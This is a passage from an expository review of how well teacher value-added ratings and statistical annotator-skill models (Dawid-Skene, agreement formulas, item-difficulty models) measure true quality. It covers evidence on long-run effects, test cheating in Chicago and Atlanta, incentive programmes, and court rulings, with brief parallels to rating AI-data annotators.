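| Planned to attend college | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Planned to attend a four-year college | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

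None of the effects in the last column differs significantly from zero. Rothstein concludes that ratings are less informative about long-run effects than the New York results imply, and perhaps completely uninformative.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied to Rothstein by simulating data in which their own assumptions held, and found that his added controls gave wrong answers. They acknowledge that unrecorded differences between students could still bias the classroom comparison, and put more trust in the staff changes. They reject the last column because earlier scores also go into the ratings, the same objection they made in the dispute over forecast bias. They also argue that the North Carolina sample is too small to count against them. For college plans, the 95 percent confidence interval in the last column runs from about −0.06 to 0.88, which includes both zero and the New York estimate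 for attendance.

A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are true of real families. Still, every estimate in the table is positive, and two methods give consistent results for college attendance in New York. Highly rated teachers probably raise college attendance somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that they raise students' later earnings is weaker because no second method confirms it.

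### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided most of these problems by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses. Students must also take the follow-on courses, even if their first professor was bad. The study measured each introductory calculus professor's effect on grades in calculus and in later math, science and engineering courses.

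Lenient grading cannot explain differences in the calculus grades. All professors used the same syllabus and exams, and they graded the exams together, with one professor marking the first question for every student, another marking the second, and so on. The introductory course had no quizzes or assignments set by individual professors.

A professor one standard deviation better at raising calculus grades raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors' effects on later courses varied about as much, but different professors did well. Carrell and West ranked the professors on both measures and found a correlation of −0.68 between the rankings. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus grades and sixth in student evaluations.

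Carrell and West divide a professor's effect on later courses into two parts:

$$\lambda_j^{\text{later}} = \rho\,\lambda_j^{\text{now}} + \varphi_j$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the effect on calculus grades that carries over, and $\varphi_j$ is anything that helps students later but that the calculus exam did not measure. They estimate $\rho$ by dividing the covariance of the two effects by the variance of the first, which gives −0.0004/0.0028, or about −0.14. The covariance is not significantly different from zero and implies a correlation of about −0.15, much weaker than the −0.68 between the rankings. The study is therefore good evidence that calculus grades did not identify the professors who helped students later, but weaker evidence that raising those grades did harm.

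Differences between junior and senior staff make a real trade-off more plausible. Compared with lecturers, who were mostly younger officers with master's degrees, associate and full professors scored 0.69 standard deviations lower on calculus results and 0.70 higher on later results. All the professors saw the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have stuck closely to the tested material while senior colleagues taught it more broadly, but they had no data on what happened in class.

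### Attendance, discipline and course grades

A teacher may also affect students in ways that no academic test measures. Jackson (2016), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, studied 537,241 ninth graders in North Carolina and estimated each algebra or English teacher's effect on test scores and on a behavior index. The index combines absences, suspensions, grades in all courses, and whether the student started tenth grade on time. It gives the most weight to grades and on-time progress. Jackson uses it as an indirect measure of skills such as motivation and self-restraint.

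Students with high test scores also tended to do well on the index (a correlation of about 0.5). But the correlation between teachers' effects on scores and their effects on the index was only 0.16, so teachers who were good at raising scores were only slightly more likely than other teachers to be good at raising the index.

| Teacher one standard deviation better at raising | Change in high school graduation |
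|---|---|
| Test scores, ignoring behavior | +0.13 percentage points |
| Test scores, holding the behavior effect constant | +0.11 percentage points |
| The behavior index, holding the test effect constant | +0.78 percentage points |

Using both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' effects on graduation. Results were similar for dropping out, taking the SAT and planning to attend college.

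The comparison somewhat favors the behavior index, because a student who fails courses or repeats ninth grade is already less likely to graduate. The estimates also come from statistical adjustment, and Blazar's random-assignment study found serious bias in some ratings of this kind. Jackson warns against using the index directly to evaluate teachers, because they can manipulate grades and suspensions. For example, a teacher could get a better score by never reporting misbehavior.

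### How scores can fade while benefits last

Fade-out is a loss of relative position, so it can happen even when students forget nothing. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher covers fractions unusually well. If other students master fractions in fifth grade, that teacher's former students lose their lead on the math test. But they may also have picked up a habit that year, such as finishing homework, that helps them in college and work.

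The size of the New York earnings effect fits this explanation. A teacher one standard deviation better raised scores by 0.13 standard deviations. Among students with similar histories, those who scored one standard deviation higher earned 12 percent more at 28, so the original gain would predict a rise in earnings of 0.13 × 12, or about 1.6 percent. If only the quarter of the gain that lasted on later tests mattered, the predicted rise would be about 0.4 percent. The estimates of 1.34 and 1.65 percent are much closer to 1.6 percent.

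Part of the long-run effect may also come from better teachers in later years, since a student who does well may get into a more advanced class. Chetty and colleagues estimated that this accounts for about a fifth of the effect in grades 4 to 7.

Jackson suggests that skills missed by tests explain why teachers can matter in the long run even though test gains fade. But those skills can explain the New York results only if students of teachers with high test ratings also have more of them. Controlling for Jackson's behavior index lowered the test rating's effect on graduation only from 0.13 to 0.11, so the index accounts for little of that effect. Some other benefit that comes with high test gains probably matters too, but none of these studies identifies it.

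### Accurate ratings, wrong rankings

These studies fit together once average benefits are separated from individual rankings. Let $m_j$ be a person's true effect on the measured outcome, in standard deviations, and $\tau_j$ the person's effect on the wanted outcome, with both averaging zero. Then

$$\tau_j = \kappa\,m_j + r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the part of the wanted effect unrelated to the measured one. The correlation between the two effects is

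$$\rho = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 + \sigma_r^2}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of $r_j$ (and $\rho$ is no longer the carry-over share from the calculus study). The New York study estimates $\kappa$. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the correlation can be low because $\sigma_r$ can be large. If both effects follow bell curves, the chance that the better of two randomly chosen people on the measured outcome is also better on the wanted one is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

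| Correlation between measured and wanted effects | Pairs ranked correctly on the wanted outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At the correlations Rothstein found between teachers' one-year and two-year effects, even a one-year rating with no noise or bias would put 33 to 40 percent of teacher pairs in the wrong order by two-year effect. Randomly assigning next year's classes would not reveal these errors if researchers checked the ratings only against next year's test scores.

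Suppose Teacher A is one standard deviation above average at raising test scores and half a standard deviation below average at improving behavior, and Teacher B is one below on test scores and half above on behavior. Jackson's estimates put A's predicted effect on graduation at 0.11 − 0.39, or −0.28 percentage points, and B's at +0.28. The test rating correctly puts A two standard deviations ahead, but B's students are more likely to graduate.

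The same score gain can also be worth more in one subject than in another. Chetty and colleagues estimate that when an elementary teacher raises English scores, the quality of the colleges students attend rises 2.3 times as much as it does for an equal gain in math. A district that ranked math and English specialists together by score gains would undervalue the English teachers.

An employer can still gain on average from a rating that misranks many individuals. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's total lifetime earnings by about $250,000 in present value. The gain would be about $185,000 if the district had to choose whom to replace using three years of noisy ratings. Both estimates depend on the disputed earnings effect.

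Rating annotators by how often they match the answers to test questions, and demonstrators by the share of tasks they complete, could misrank them in the same way. For example, demonstrations that look good can still train worse policies.

Chetty and colleagues could not reliably rate teachers directly by their former students' earnings. When they tried, the teachers appeared to have substantial "effects" on the incomes of the students' parents. Earlier test scores capture much of a student's academic ability but not, for example, family connections that lead to a good job, and the researchers had no earlier measure of expected earnings to control for. Even a fair rating of this kind would arrive more than a decade after the class ended. The researchers suggest instead comparing test-based ratings with principals' evaluations and classroom observations, to see which best predicts students'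 later outcomes when a highly rated teacher joins a school.

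## Teacher ratings with pay and jobs at stake: cheating, behavior and court cases

Most of the evidence that value-added ratings predict students' results comes from settings where little depended on the ratings. Nobody could lose a job over the researchers' ratings in the Los Angeles or Measures of Effective Teaching experiments, and nearly all the New York data predate the city's use of value-added in tenure decisions. Once pay or a job depends on a rating, teachers have a reason to raise it by any means available.

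In 1976 the social psychologist Donald Campbell described this as a general pattern, now called Campbell's law. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was achievement tests, which he thought could be good indicators of learning under normal teaching, but not once scores became the goal of teaching.

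With stakes attached, teacher $j$'s rating has an extra part:

$$\hat{\gamma}_j = \gamma_j + b_j + g_j + e_j$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the true effect, $b_j$ is lasting bias from sorting, $e_j$ is noise, and $g_j$ is the amount the teacher adds to scores by gaming. $g_j$ is probably small for everyone when there are no stakes, but with stakes it depends on each teacher's scruples and opportunities.

Random assignment and repeated measurement can both miss gaming. A teacher who coaches every class for the same test will have a stable rating that correctly predicts the next class's scores, even if a lottery picks the students. Detecting $g_j$ requires a result the teacher could not game, such as a supervised retest or the students' scores a year later.

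### Altered answer sheets in Chicago and Atlanta

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt used the following year's scores to look for teachers and administrators who had tampered with tests. They had every answer that Chicago students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000, covering about 40,000 classroom-years. They searched for classrooms that showed two signs of cheating together.

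One sign is a large gain that vanishes. Altered answers raise this year's scores but teach the students nothing, so the next year's gain should be unusually small. If $r_t$ is the percentile rank of a class's average gain in year $t$, written as a number from 0 to 1, the measure is

$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

In an invented example, a class ranks at 0.98 this year, and the same students rank at 0.05 the next. Their SCORE is 0.96 + 0.90, or 1.86. An excellent teacher's students might rank at 0.98 and then 0.50, for a SCORE of 1.21.

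The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers, because someone in a hurry will often change the answers to the same run of questions on many answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt predicted each student's answers from past scores, future scores and background, then searched every class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked how similar the answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether students missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

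An honest class can have suspicious answers or vanishing gains by luck. Across most classrooms, the two were only weakly related, but among those with the most suspicious answers, the share with vanishing gains rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in the middle of the distribution to predict how many classes in this extreme group would have vanishing gains without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. The estimate depends on honest classes showing the same relationship at the extreme as in the middle.

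They estimated that cheating affected 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classes on any one test and 3.4 to 5.6 percent on at least one of the four tests given each year. The true figures are probably higher. In simulations, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of teachers who changed six answers for half the class, and 4 percent of those who changed three answers for a quarter of the class. It wrongly flagged about 2 percent of very good teachers.

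The strongest evidence came in 2002, when the district retested more than 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the regular test. The table shows gains since the previous spring, in the test's standard score units.

| Classrooms | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Math, regular test | Math, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
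| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| City average | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

On the regular math test, the likely cheaters and the apparently excellent teachers had almost the same gains, so they would have received similar ratings based on gains, but their results differed on the retest. The second row illustrates that a weak teacher can cheat and end up looking average rather than outstanding. An annotation company could use supervised retests in the same way, for example when it suspects that annotators are having an AI model do their work.

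Cheating increased where the incentives to cheat were stronger. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached national norms in reading. It also stopped promoting students in certain grades who missed minimum scores. In classes one standard deviation below average in earlier achievement, one policy raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with a base rate of 1.1 percent per test. (The article's text and table differ on which policy had the larger effect.) Cheating did not rise significantly in classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy. The threat of replacing staff had this effect even though the district had not yet done so at any elementary school on probation.

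Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Classes that combined two grades, where a cheater would have needed two sets of answers, were 65 percent less likely to show signs of it. Jacob and Levitt conclude that ordinary test security could prevent much of this kind of cheating at low cost.

Under a value-added model, cheating also harms the next teacher, just as private coaching before a test does. If altered answers add 10 points to a class's scores and the coefficient on the earlier score is 0.7, an honest teacher who takes over the class will be rated 7 points too low.

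Atlanta had a larger scandal. In 2011 state investigators reported that 178 educators, including 38 principals, had taken part in cheating on Georgia's 2009 tests. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and 82 people confessed. The investigation began because an unusual number of wrong answers had been erased and changed to right ones. The district set each school yearly score targets, and inflated scores in one year made the next year's target harder to reach honestly. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering. Neither city's main incentives came from value-added ratings of individual teachers, but those ratings use the same kind of test scores.

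### Raising scores within the rules

Teachers can also raise scores without breaking any rule. In many of the classrooms Jacob and Levitt studied, nearly every student's answer sheet ended with a long string of the same letter. The test had no penalty for guessing, so a teacher could say the students had been taught in advance to fill in the blanks. Jacob and Levitt left this practice out of their estimates because they couldn't be confident it was cheating.

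Narrow test preparation is harder to detect because it looks like teaching. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) cites two districts where teachers responded to high-stakes tests by replacing writing assignments with practice at finding mistakes in prepared passages. Some teachers in Arizona assigned only math story problems in the format of the Iowa test. Students taught this way may improve on the test but still write badly or struggle with unfamiliar problems.

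Schools can also influence which students take the test. Jacob and Levitt cite studies that found schools placed more students in special education after high-stakes testing began, and suspended more disruptive students during testing periods. A value-added model removes part of the incentive to exclude low scorers, because a student with low earlier scores also has a low expected score. But a teacher still gains by avoiding students who are likely to do worse than their records predict, such as a child whose parents have just separated.

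Growth measures also give educators an incentive to lower the starting score. Suppose a district measures growth from a test that teachers give in September, again with a coefficient of 0.7. A teacher who rushes the students through it and lowers their scores by 10 points gains 7 points of value-added by spring. Using the previous spring's test avoids this problem if another teacher had the class then. It doesn't help if the same teacher keeps the class for two years, or if a principal is judged on growth from third to fifth grade and so benefits from poor third-grade scores.

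### Dismissals and bonuses in Washington, DC

Stakes can also make people work better or lead weak performers to leave, but *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) reviews several randomized trials of US teacher bonuses, most of which found no effect on student achievement. In Nashville, for example, middle school math teachers could earn up to $15,000 a year if their students did well enough, but scores didn't detectably rise.

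Washington's IMPACT system, which began in 2009–10, had much stronger incentives. It gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175 ("ineffective") immediately, and those who scored from 175 to 249 ("minimally effective") if they didn't improve within a year. Teachers who scored 350 or above ("highly effective") could get a bonus of up to $25,000, and a second such rating in a row brought a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

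IMPACT relied mainly on classroom observations. Value-added made up half the score for reading and math teachers in grades 4 to 8, but about 83 percent of general-education teachers had no value-added score. For them, observations counted for 75 percent of the total. Another 10 percent depended on learning goals that teachers chose themselves with an administrator's approval, which gave them a reason to choose easy ones.

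Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers just below and just above the cutoffs, a method called regression discontinuity. A teacher with 249 points is probably much like one with 250, but only the first faces dismissal. For the dismissal cutoff, they estimated

$$Y_i = \alpha\, I(S_i \le 0) + f(S_i) + \theta X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is what teacher $i$ did the next year, $S_i$ is the teacher's score minus 249, and $I(S_i \le 0)$ equals 1 for teachers below the "effective" range. The function $f$ accounts for the gradual relationship between scores and later results, and $X_i$ covers the teacher's characteristics. The jump at the cutoff, $\alpha$, is the effect of the threat.

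| Incentive | Effect on leaving the district | Effect on next year's IMPACT score |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal threat, first year of ratings | +3 to +6 percentage points (not significant) | −2 to −3 points (not significant) |
| Dismissal threat, second year of ratings | +11 to +13 percentage points | +12.6 points (0.27 standard deviations) |
| Chance of a permanent raise | About −3 percentage points (not significant) | +10.9 points (0.24 standard deviations) |

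About 20 percent of teachers just above the dismissal cutoff left in the second year, and the threat of dismissal increased departures just below it by more than half. These departures were voluntary, because the analysis excluded teachers the district had to dismiss. The effect may have differed between the two years because the threat became more credible. The district first dismissed teachers for two consecutive "minimally effective" ratings in the summer of 2011, just as the second group received its scores.

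The improvement is harder to interpret because Dee and Wyckoff measured it with the same score that determined the rewards. Principals might have been generous to colleagues whose jobs were at risk, but observers from outside the school raised these teachers' scores almost as much as principals did. The district also announced only one of the usual five classroom visits in advance. Value-added scores rose too among the threatened teachers who had them. For teachers seeking a permanent raise, the gains came from observations and other judgments, not from value-added. The effect for these teachers was smaller and no longer significant when Dee and Wyckoff used only scores close to the cutoff.

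Teachers who expected to improve anyway may also have been more likely to stay. Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers could predict their own improvement, and point out that the district benefits either way. They also checked whether cheating explained the results. Test-security firms found serious violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year, and excluding those teachers made no practical difference.

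The federal What Works Clearinghouse (2014) found that the 2013 version of the study did not meet its standards because the paper lacked the information needed to check whether the groups had been similar to begin with or whether missing data had made them unequal. A journal published the study in 2015. The study's estimates apply only to teachers near the cutoffs, in a city that could find good replacements. Teachers who left at the end of 2010–11 scored an average of 255, compared with 281 for the new teachers the next year.

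### Why the reforms had no average effect nationally

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC reformed their teacher evaluations. The reforms began in different years, so Bleiberg and colleagues could compare changes in student achievement between states that had started and states that had not. They found no average effect on test scores, and they could rule out increases as small as 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation and college enrollment.

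Scores did not rise detectably on either the states' high-stakes tests or the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for teachers. If teachers had mainly responded by gaming the state tests, scores on those tests should have risen more than scores on the federal one. The reforms therefore seem to have produced little extra learning and little score inflation on average, though gains in some places could have hidden losses in others.

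States with more of the features that experts recommend, such as several observations and consequences for pay or tenure, did no better than states with fewer. The exceptions were six systems that the National Council on Teacher Quality had called exemplary: Washington, D.C., Dallas, Denver, Newark, Tennessee and New Mexico. In the working-paper version of the study, they gained about 0.09 standard deviations in math and 0.07 in English. But the council chose them partly because their results had improved, so the evaluation systems may not have caused the gains.

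Bleiberg and colleagues offer five explanations for the national result:

- Teachers' unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states, and some states made only token changes to compete for federal money.
- Federal officials could change state laws, but thousands of districts and principals decided what happened in schools.
- Principals had too little time and training to give useful feedback, and often put the paperwork first.
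- Early successes came from unusual places such as Washington, where the mayor controlled the schools and replacement teachers were easier to find.
- Teachers' jobs became less secure and less satisfying, but their pay did not rise to compensate.

The study did not test these explanations against each other. Fewer than 1 percent of teachers nationally received an unsatisfactory rating under the new systems, which suggests that many states never created the incentives they had planned. In Washington, the threat of dismissal had no clear effect until the district had shown it would follow through.

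Even strict enforcement might have had effects too small for the study to detect. Bleiberg and colleagues cite a simulation in which dismissing a fifth of second-year teachers raised achievement by 0.018 standard deviations. That is barely more than the smallest gain the published study could rule out. The results are strong evidence against large gains from the reforms as states carried them out, but weak evidence about the effects of regularly dismissing low-rated teachers.

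### What the courts decided

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, received 14 of 20 points for student growth in 2012–13 and 1 the next year, although her students' test results were similar in both years. In *Lederman v. King* (2016), a state trial judge threw out the second score as "arbitrary and capricious". The judge cited evidence that the model was biased against teachers whose students were far above or below average, and that small classes made its results erratic. Students who already had very high scores also had little room to show growth. The state had not explained the fall from 14 to 1, and its grading curve required some teachers to rank low however well their students did. The judge did not rule on the whole system because New York had since changed its rules.

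In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district bought its ratings from the software company SAS, which treated the formulas and computer code as trade secrets. An error could come from a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and even the union's expert could not reproduce the scores with the available information. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because each teacher's score depended on the others' and a correction meant rerunning the whole analysis.

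The judge therefore let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district was denying them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away a protected interest such as a public job. The judge rejected their separate claim that the ratings were too inaccurate to use at all. To survive that kind of claim, a policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate goal, and even a poor measure can have one. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court had applied the same standard to uphold a Florida system that rated some teachers by the scores of students or subjects they did not teach.

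The Houston case settled later in 2017, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not verify. The constitutional argument would not help most annotators, who are contractors for private companies, because it protects only public employees from the government. But a contractor who loses work over a secret accuracy score has the same practical problem, because nobody outside the company can check the score for errors.

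In December 2015, a New Mexico state judge issued a preliminary injunction that barred the state from punishing teachers based on its evaluations until it could show that the system was reliable and fair. Before a trial settled the question, a new governor took office in 2019, and the state dropped test scores from its evaluations. The injunction was in force for part of the period in which Bleiberg and colleagues counted New Mexico among the exemplary systems, which is another reason not to credit the state's gains to consequences for teachers.

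In 2022, 30 states still required teachers' ratings to use data on student growth, but those data can include locally chosen learning goals as well as value-added. *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, 2023) lists Colorado, Florida, North Carolina, Maine and Utah among the states still using large-scale tests to hold teachers accountable. The list comes from a 2020 survey and also includes New Mexico, so it is not a reliable guide to current policy. New York passed a law in 2024 that lets districts stop using test scores in teacher evaluations.

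### Pay for percentile

Barlevy and Neal tried to design a bonus that would reward teaching but not coaching for a particular test. Testing agencies normally reuse some questions or keep the format similar so they can compare scores across years, and this predictability lets teachers coach for the test. Barlevy and Neal's scheme, pay for percentile, uses only the rank order of students' scores, so the district can give a completely new test every year, with no repeated questions or familiar format.

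The district groups each student with others who began the year at the same level in similar classrooms. At the end of the year, it ranks the students within each group. Each teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of their students' percentile ranks.

In an invented example, Teacher A has two students. One started at 40 points and finished at 52, while four similar students finished at 45, 48, 50 and 60. A's student beat three of the four, for a rank of 0.75. The other started at 80 and finished at 83, ahead of one of four similar students, for a rank of 0.25. The two ranks add up to 1, so at $1,000 per rank point, A's bonus is $1,000. If next year's test used a different scale, the bonus would still depend only on which students scored higher than others.

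Barlevy and Neal show that under certain conditions this bonus leads teachers to put in the amount of effort that is best for society. In their basic model, a student's skill at the end of the year is

$$a'_{ij} = g(a_i) + t_j + \alpha e_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $g(a_i)$ depends on the student's starting skill, $t_j$ is teacher $j$'s effort for the whole class, $e_{ij}$ is individual tutoring, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is luck. When two students start at the same level, $g(a_i)$ cancels out, so only teaching and luck decide who finishes ahead.

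Let $h(0)$ measure how much a small advantage in teaching raises the chance of winning such a contest when the two teachers otherwise make equal efforts. If the teacher has $N$ students and earns $b$ for each contest won, one more unit of whole-class effort brings the teacher $N b\,h(0)$. If a unit of skill is worth $R$ to society, the same effort creates $NR$ of value. The two are equal when

$$b = \frac{R}{h(0)}$$

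The same bonus gives the right incentive for tutoring, which earns the teacher $b\,\alpha\,h(0)$ and is worth $R\alpha$ to society.

A noisier test makes $h(0)$ smaller, so the bonus has to be larger. A larger bonus makes cheating more tempting, and Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to prevent outright cheating. The scheme also doesn't reward skills that tests cannot rank, such as curiosity, and it depends on grouping students fairly. A teacher who regularly gets students with hidden advantages will win too many contests, and a teacher who can lower students' starting scores will have them matched against weaker opponents.

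Barlevy and Neal recommend a separate test without stakes to track progress, since ranks cannot show whether all students are improving. This test can reuse the same questions each year because teachers have no reason to coach for it.

Trials of pay for percentile have had mixed results. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different bonus schemes. Pay for percentile worked better than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* reports another experiment, which offered teachers larger rewards for improving the scores of weaker students. Achievement rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average and by 0.15 among low achievers.

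In Tanzania, bonuses for each student who mastered specific skills did at least as well as pay for percentile, a more complex scheme. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, assigned 60 schools to each scheme and 60 to a control group. They set bonuses with one test and gave a sample of students another with nothing at stake. The table shows gains over the control group after two years, in standard deviations.

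| Scheme | Test that set the bonuses | Test without stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for percentile | 0.13 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Bonuses for specific skills | 0.22 | 0.095 |

The difference between the schemes was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level on either test, but paying for specific skills was easier to run and more cost-effective. Teachers under pay for percentile expected bonuses 18 percent lower, which may have weakened their motivation. Mbiti and colleagues think students probably tried harder on the test that set the bonuses, since the two tests had similar content. A government that looked only at that test would have estimated gains two to three times as large as those on the test without stakes.

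## Statistical models that infer the skill of annotators and demonstrators

A value-added rating is based on an outcome, such as a spring test score, but an annotation company often has no outcome to use. Nobody knows the true answer to most of the items it labels, and when a model is trained on many people's labels, it is hard to trace the model's performance to one person. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to infer skill from the labels or actions themselves, mostly by comparing people who did the same or similar work. These methods rely on assumptions about how skilled and unskilled people behave, and the ratings can be badly wrong when those assumptions are false.

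### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often doctors make mistakes in compiling a patient's record. They knew neither the true answers, which would have let them count each doctor's errors, nor the error rates, which would have let them weigh the doctors' answers against each other to work out the true ones. Their method therefore guesses the true answers, uses the guess to estimate each doctor's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

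In an invented example, annotators A, B and C each label the same 200 comments as abusive or acceptable. To keep the arithmetic simple, half the comments are abusive and each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds. The comments fall into four groups: those on which all three annotators agree, and those on which only A, only B or only C disagrees with the other two.

| Who disagrees | Comments | Chance that this annotator is right, first pass | Chance at the end |
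|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 107 | | |
| A | 17 | 36% | 67% |
| B | 29 | 14% | 8% |
| C | 47 | 5% | 3% |

The first guess is that the majority is always right. By that standard, A made 17 errors in 200 comments, an accuracy of 91.5 percent, while B's accuracy is 85.5 percent and C's is 76.5 percent. The next step uses these figures to reconsider each comment. When A disagrees with B and C, the probability that A is right and both of them are wrong is 0.915 × 0.145 × 0.235, or 0.031. The probability that A is wrong and both of them are right is 0.085 × 0.855 × 0.765, or 0.056. The chance that A is right is therefore 0.031 divided by the sum of the two, or 36 percent. A now gets 36 percent of the credit for each of those 17 comments instead of none.

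| Estimated accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 91.5% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| After one repetition | 91.1% | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| At the end | 95% | 80% | 70% |

The majority vote underrated A and overrated the other two, who got credit for outvoting A even when they were wrong. By the end, the method's labels match A's on the 17 disputed comments. This takes many rounds, and Dawid and Skene called the algorithm slow but sure.

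The full method also allows for different kinds of error. Let $\theta_{jkl}$ be the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $l$ to an item whose true label is $k$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose true label is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label for item $i$, the probability that the true label $z_i$ is $k$ is

$$P(z_i = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter) explains what such a model adds to simple agreement. If someone calls 90 percent of comments abusive regardless of content, each of their labels multiplies the probability of every possible true label by the same factor, so it has no effect on the result. Someone who is too quick to see abuse but does respond to content still provides useful information, because the model can correct for the tendency. In one of the paper's worked examples,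 two of three annotators choose a label that is right for only 20 percent of items. After adjusting for each annotator's usual errors, the model gives that label an 11 percent chance of being right.

With three annotators and a single error rate for each, there is also a direct solution. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, start from the fact that two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $q_{12}$ is the share of items on which annotators 1 and 2 agree, and every error rate is below one half, annotator 1's error rate is

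$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{(q_{12}-\frac{1}{2})(q_{13}-\frac{1}{2})}{2\,(q_{23}-\frac{1}{2})}}$$

In the example, A agrees with B on 77 percent of comments and with C on 68 percent, and B agrees with C on 62 percent. The formula gives A an error rate of 5 percent, the same rate that the repeated guessing gave. Joglekar and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for each rate, because firing a worker for 1 error in 3 tasks would be much harder to justify than firing one for 10 errors in 30, even though both have the same estimated error rate.

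### When a correct minority looks unskilled

Both methods assume that once the true answer is fixed, annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments, 20 of which are sarcastic. A and B recognize the sarcasm. C, D and E take the sarcastic comments literally and all give the same wrong label. Everyone is right about the other 80.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
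|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 80% |
| C, D and E | 80% | 100% |

Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the majority vote makes C, D and E look perfect and the next round gives their labels even more weight. The wrong answer also fits the data better than the right one. If errors are independent, two people with 80 percent accuracy are both wrong on 4 percent of items, but three are all wrong on only 0.8 percent. The explanation in which fewer people erred together is therefore more likely under the model. Labeling more comments of the same kind would not remove this bias.

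Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real case in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed more than their accuracy justified. Passonneau and Carpenter also warn that the method cannot separate true answers from false ones if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

Joglekar and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets, in which workers compared photographs, answered questions about images and graded classmates' assignments. They found correlated errors in all three. Workers all agreed on some tasks and split 52 to 48 on others. Even so, the method's confidence intervals usually contained the workers' measured error rates about as often as they should. This is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but the image-question dataset could not have revealed a mistake most workers shared, because the majority's answer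 was taken as the truth.

### Item difficulty and overlap

Some shared mistakes happen simply because an item is hard. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination*, estimate the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each worker. If item $i$ has difficulty $d_i$ and worker $j$ has ability $e_j$, both between 0 and 1, and there are $k$ possible answers, the chance of a correct answer is

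$$p_{ij} = \frac{d_i}{k} + (1-d_i)\,e_j^{\,d_i}$$

Everyone answers correctly when the difficulty is 0 and guesses when it is 1. The table shows the formula's results for items with four possible answers.

| Difficulty | Worker with ability 0.9 | Worker with ability 0.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 82% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 32% | 26% | 6 points |

Items of medium difficulty separate the two workers best, so Han and colleagues rely mainly on those to estimate ability. The model can also give a higher ability estimate to a worker who scores 60 percent on medium items than to one who scores 82 percent on easy ones. For the sarcastic comments, it would count the disagreement as evidence of difficulty and penalize A and B less for being in the minority, but it would probably still treat the majority's labels as correct.

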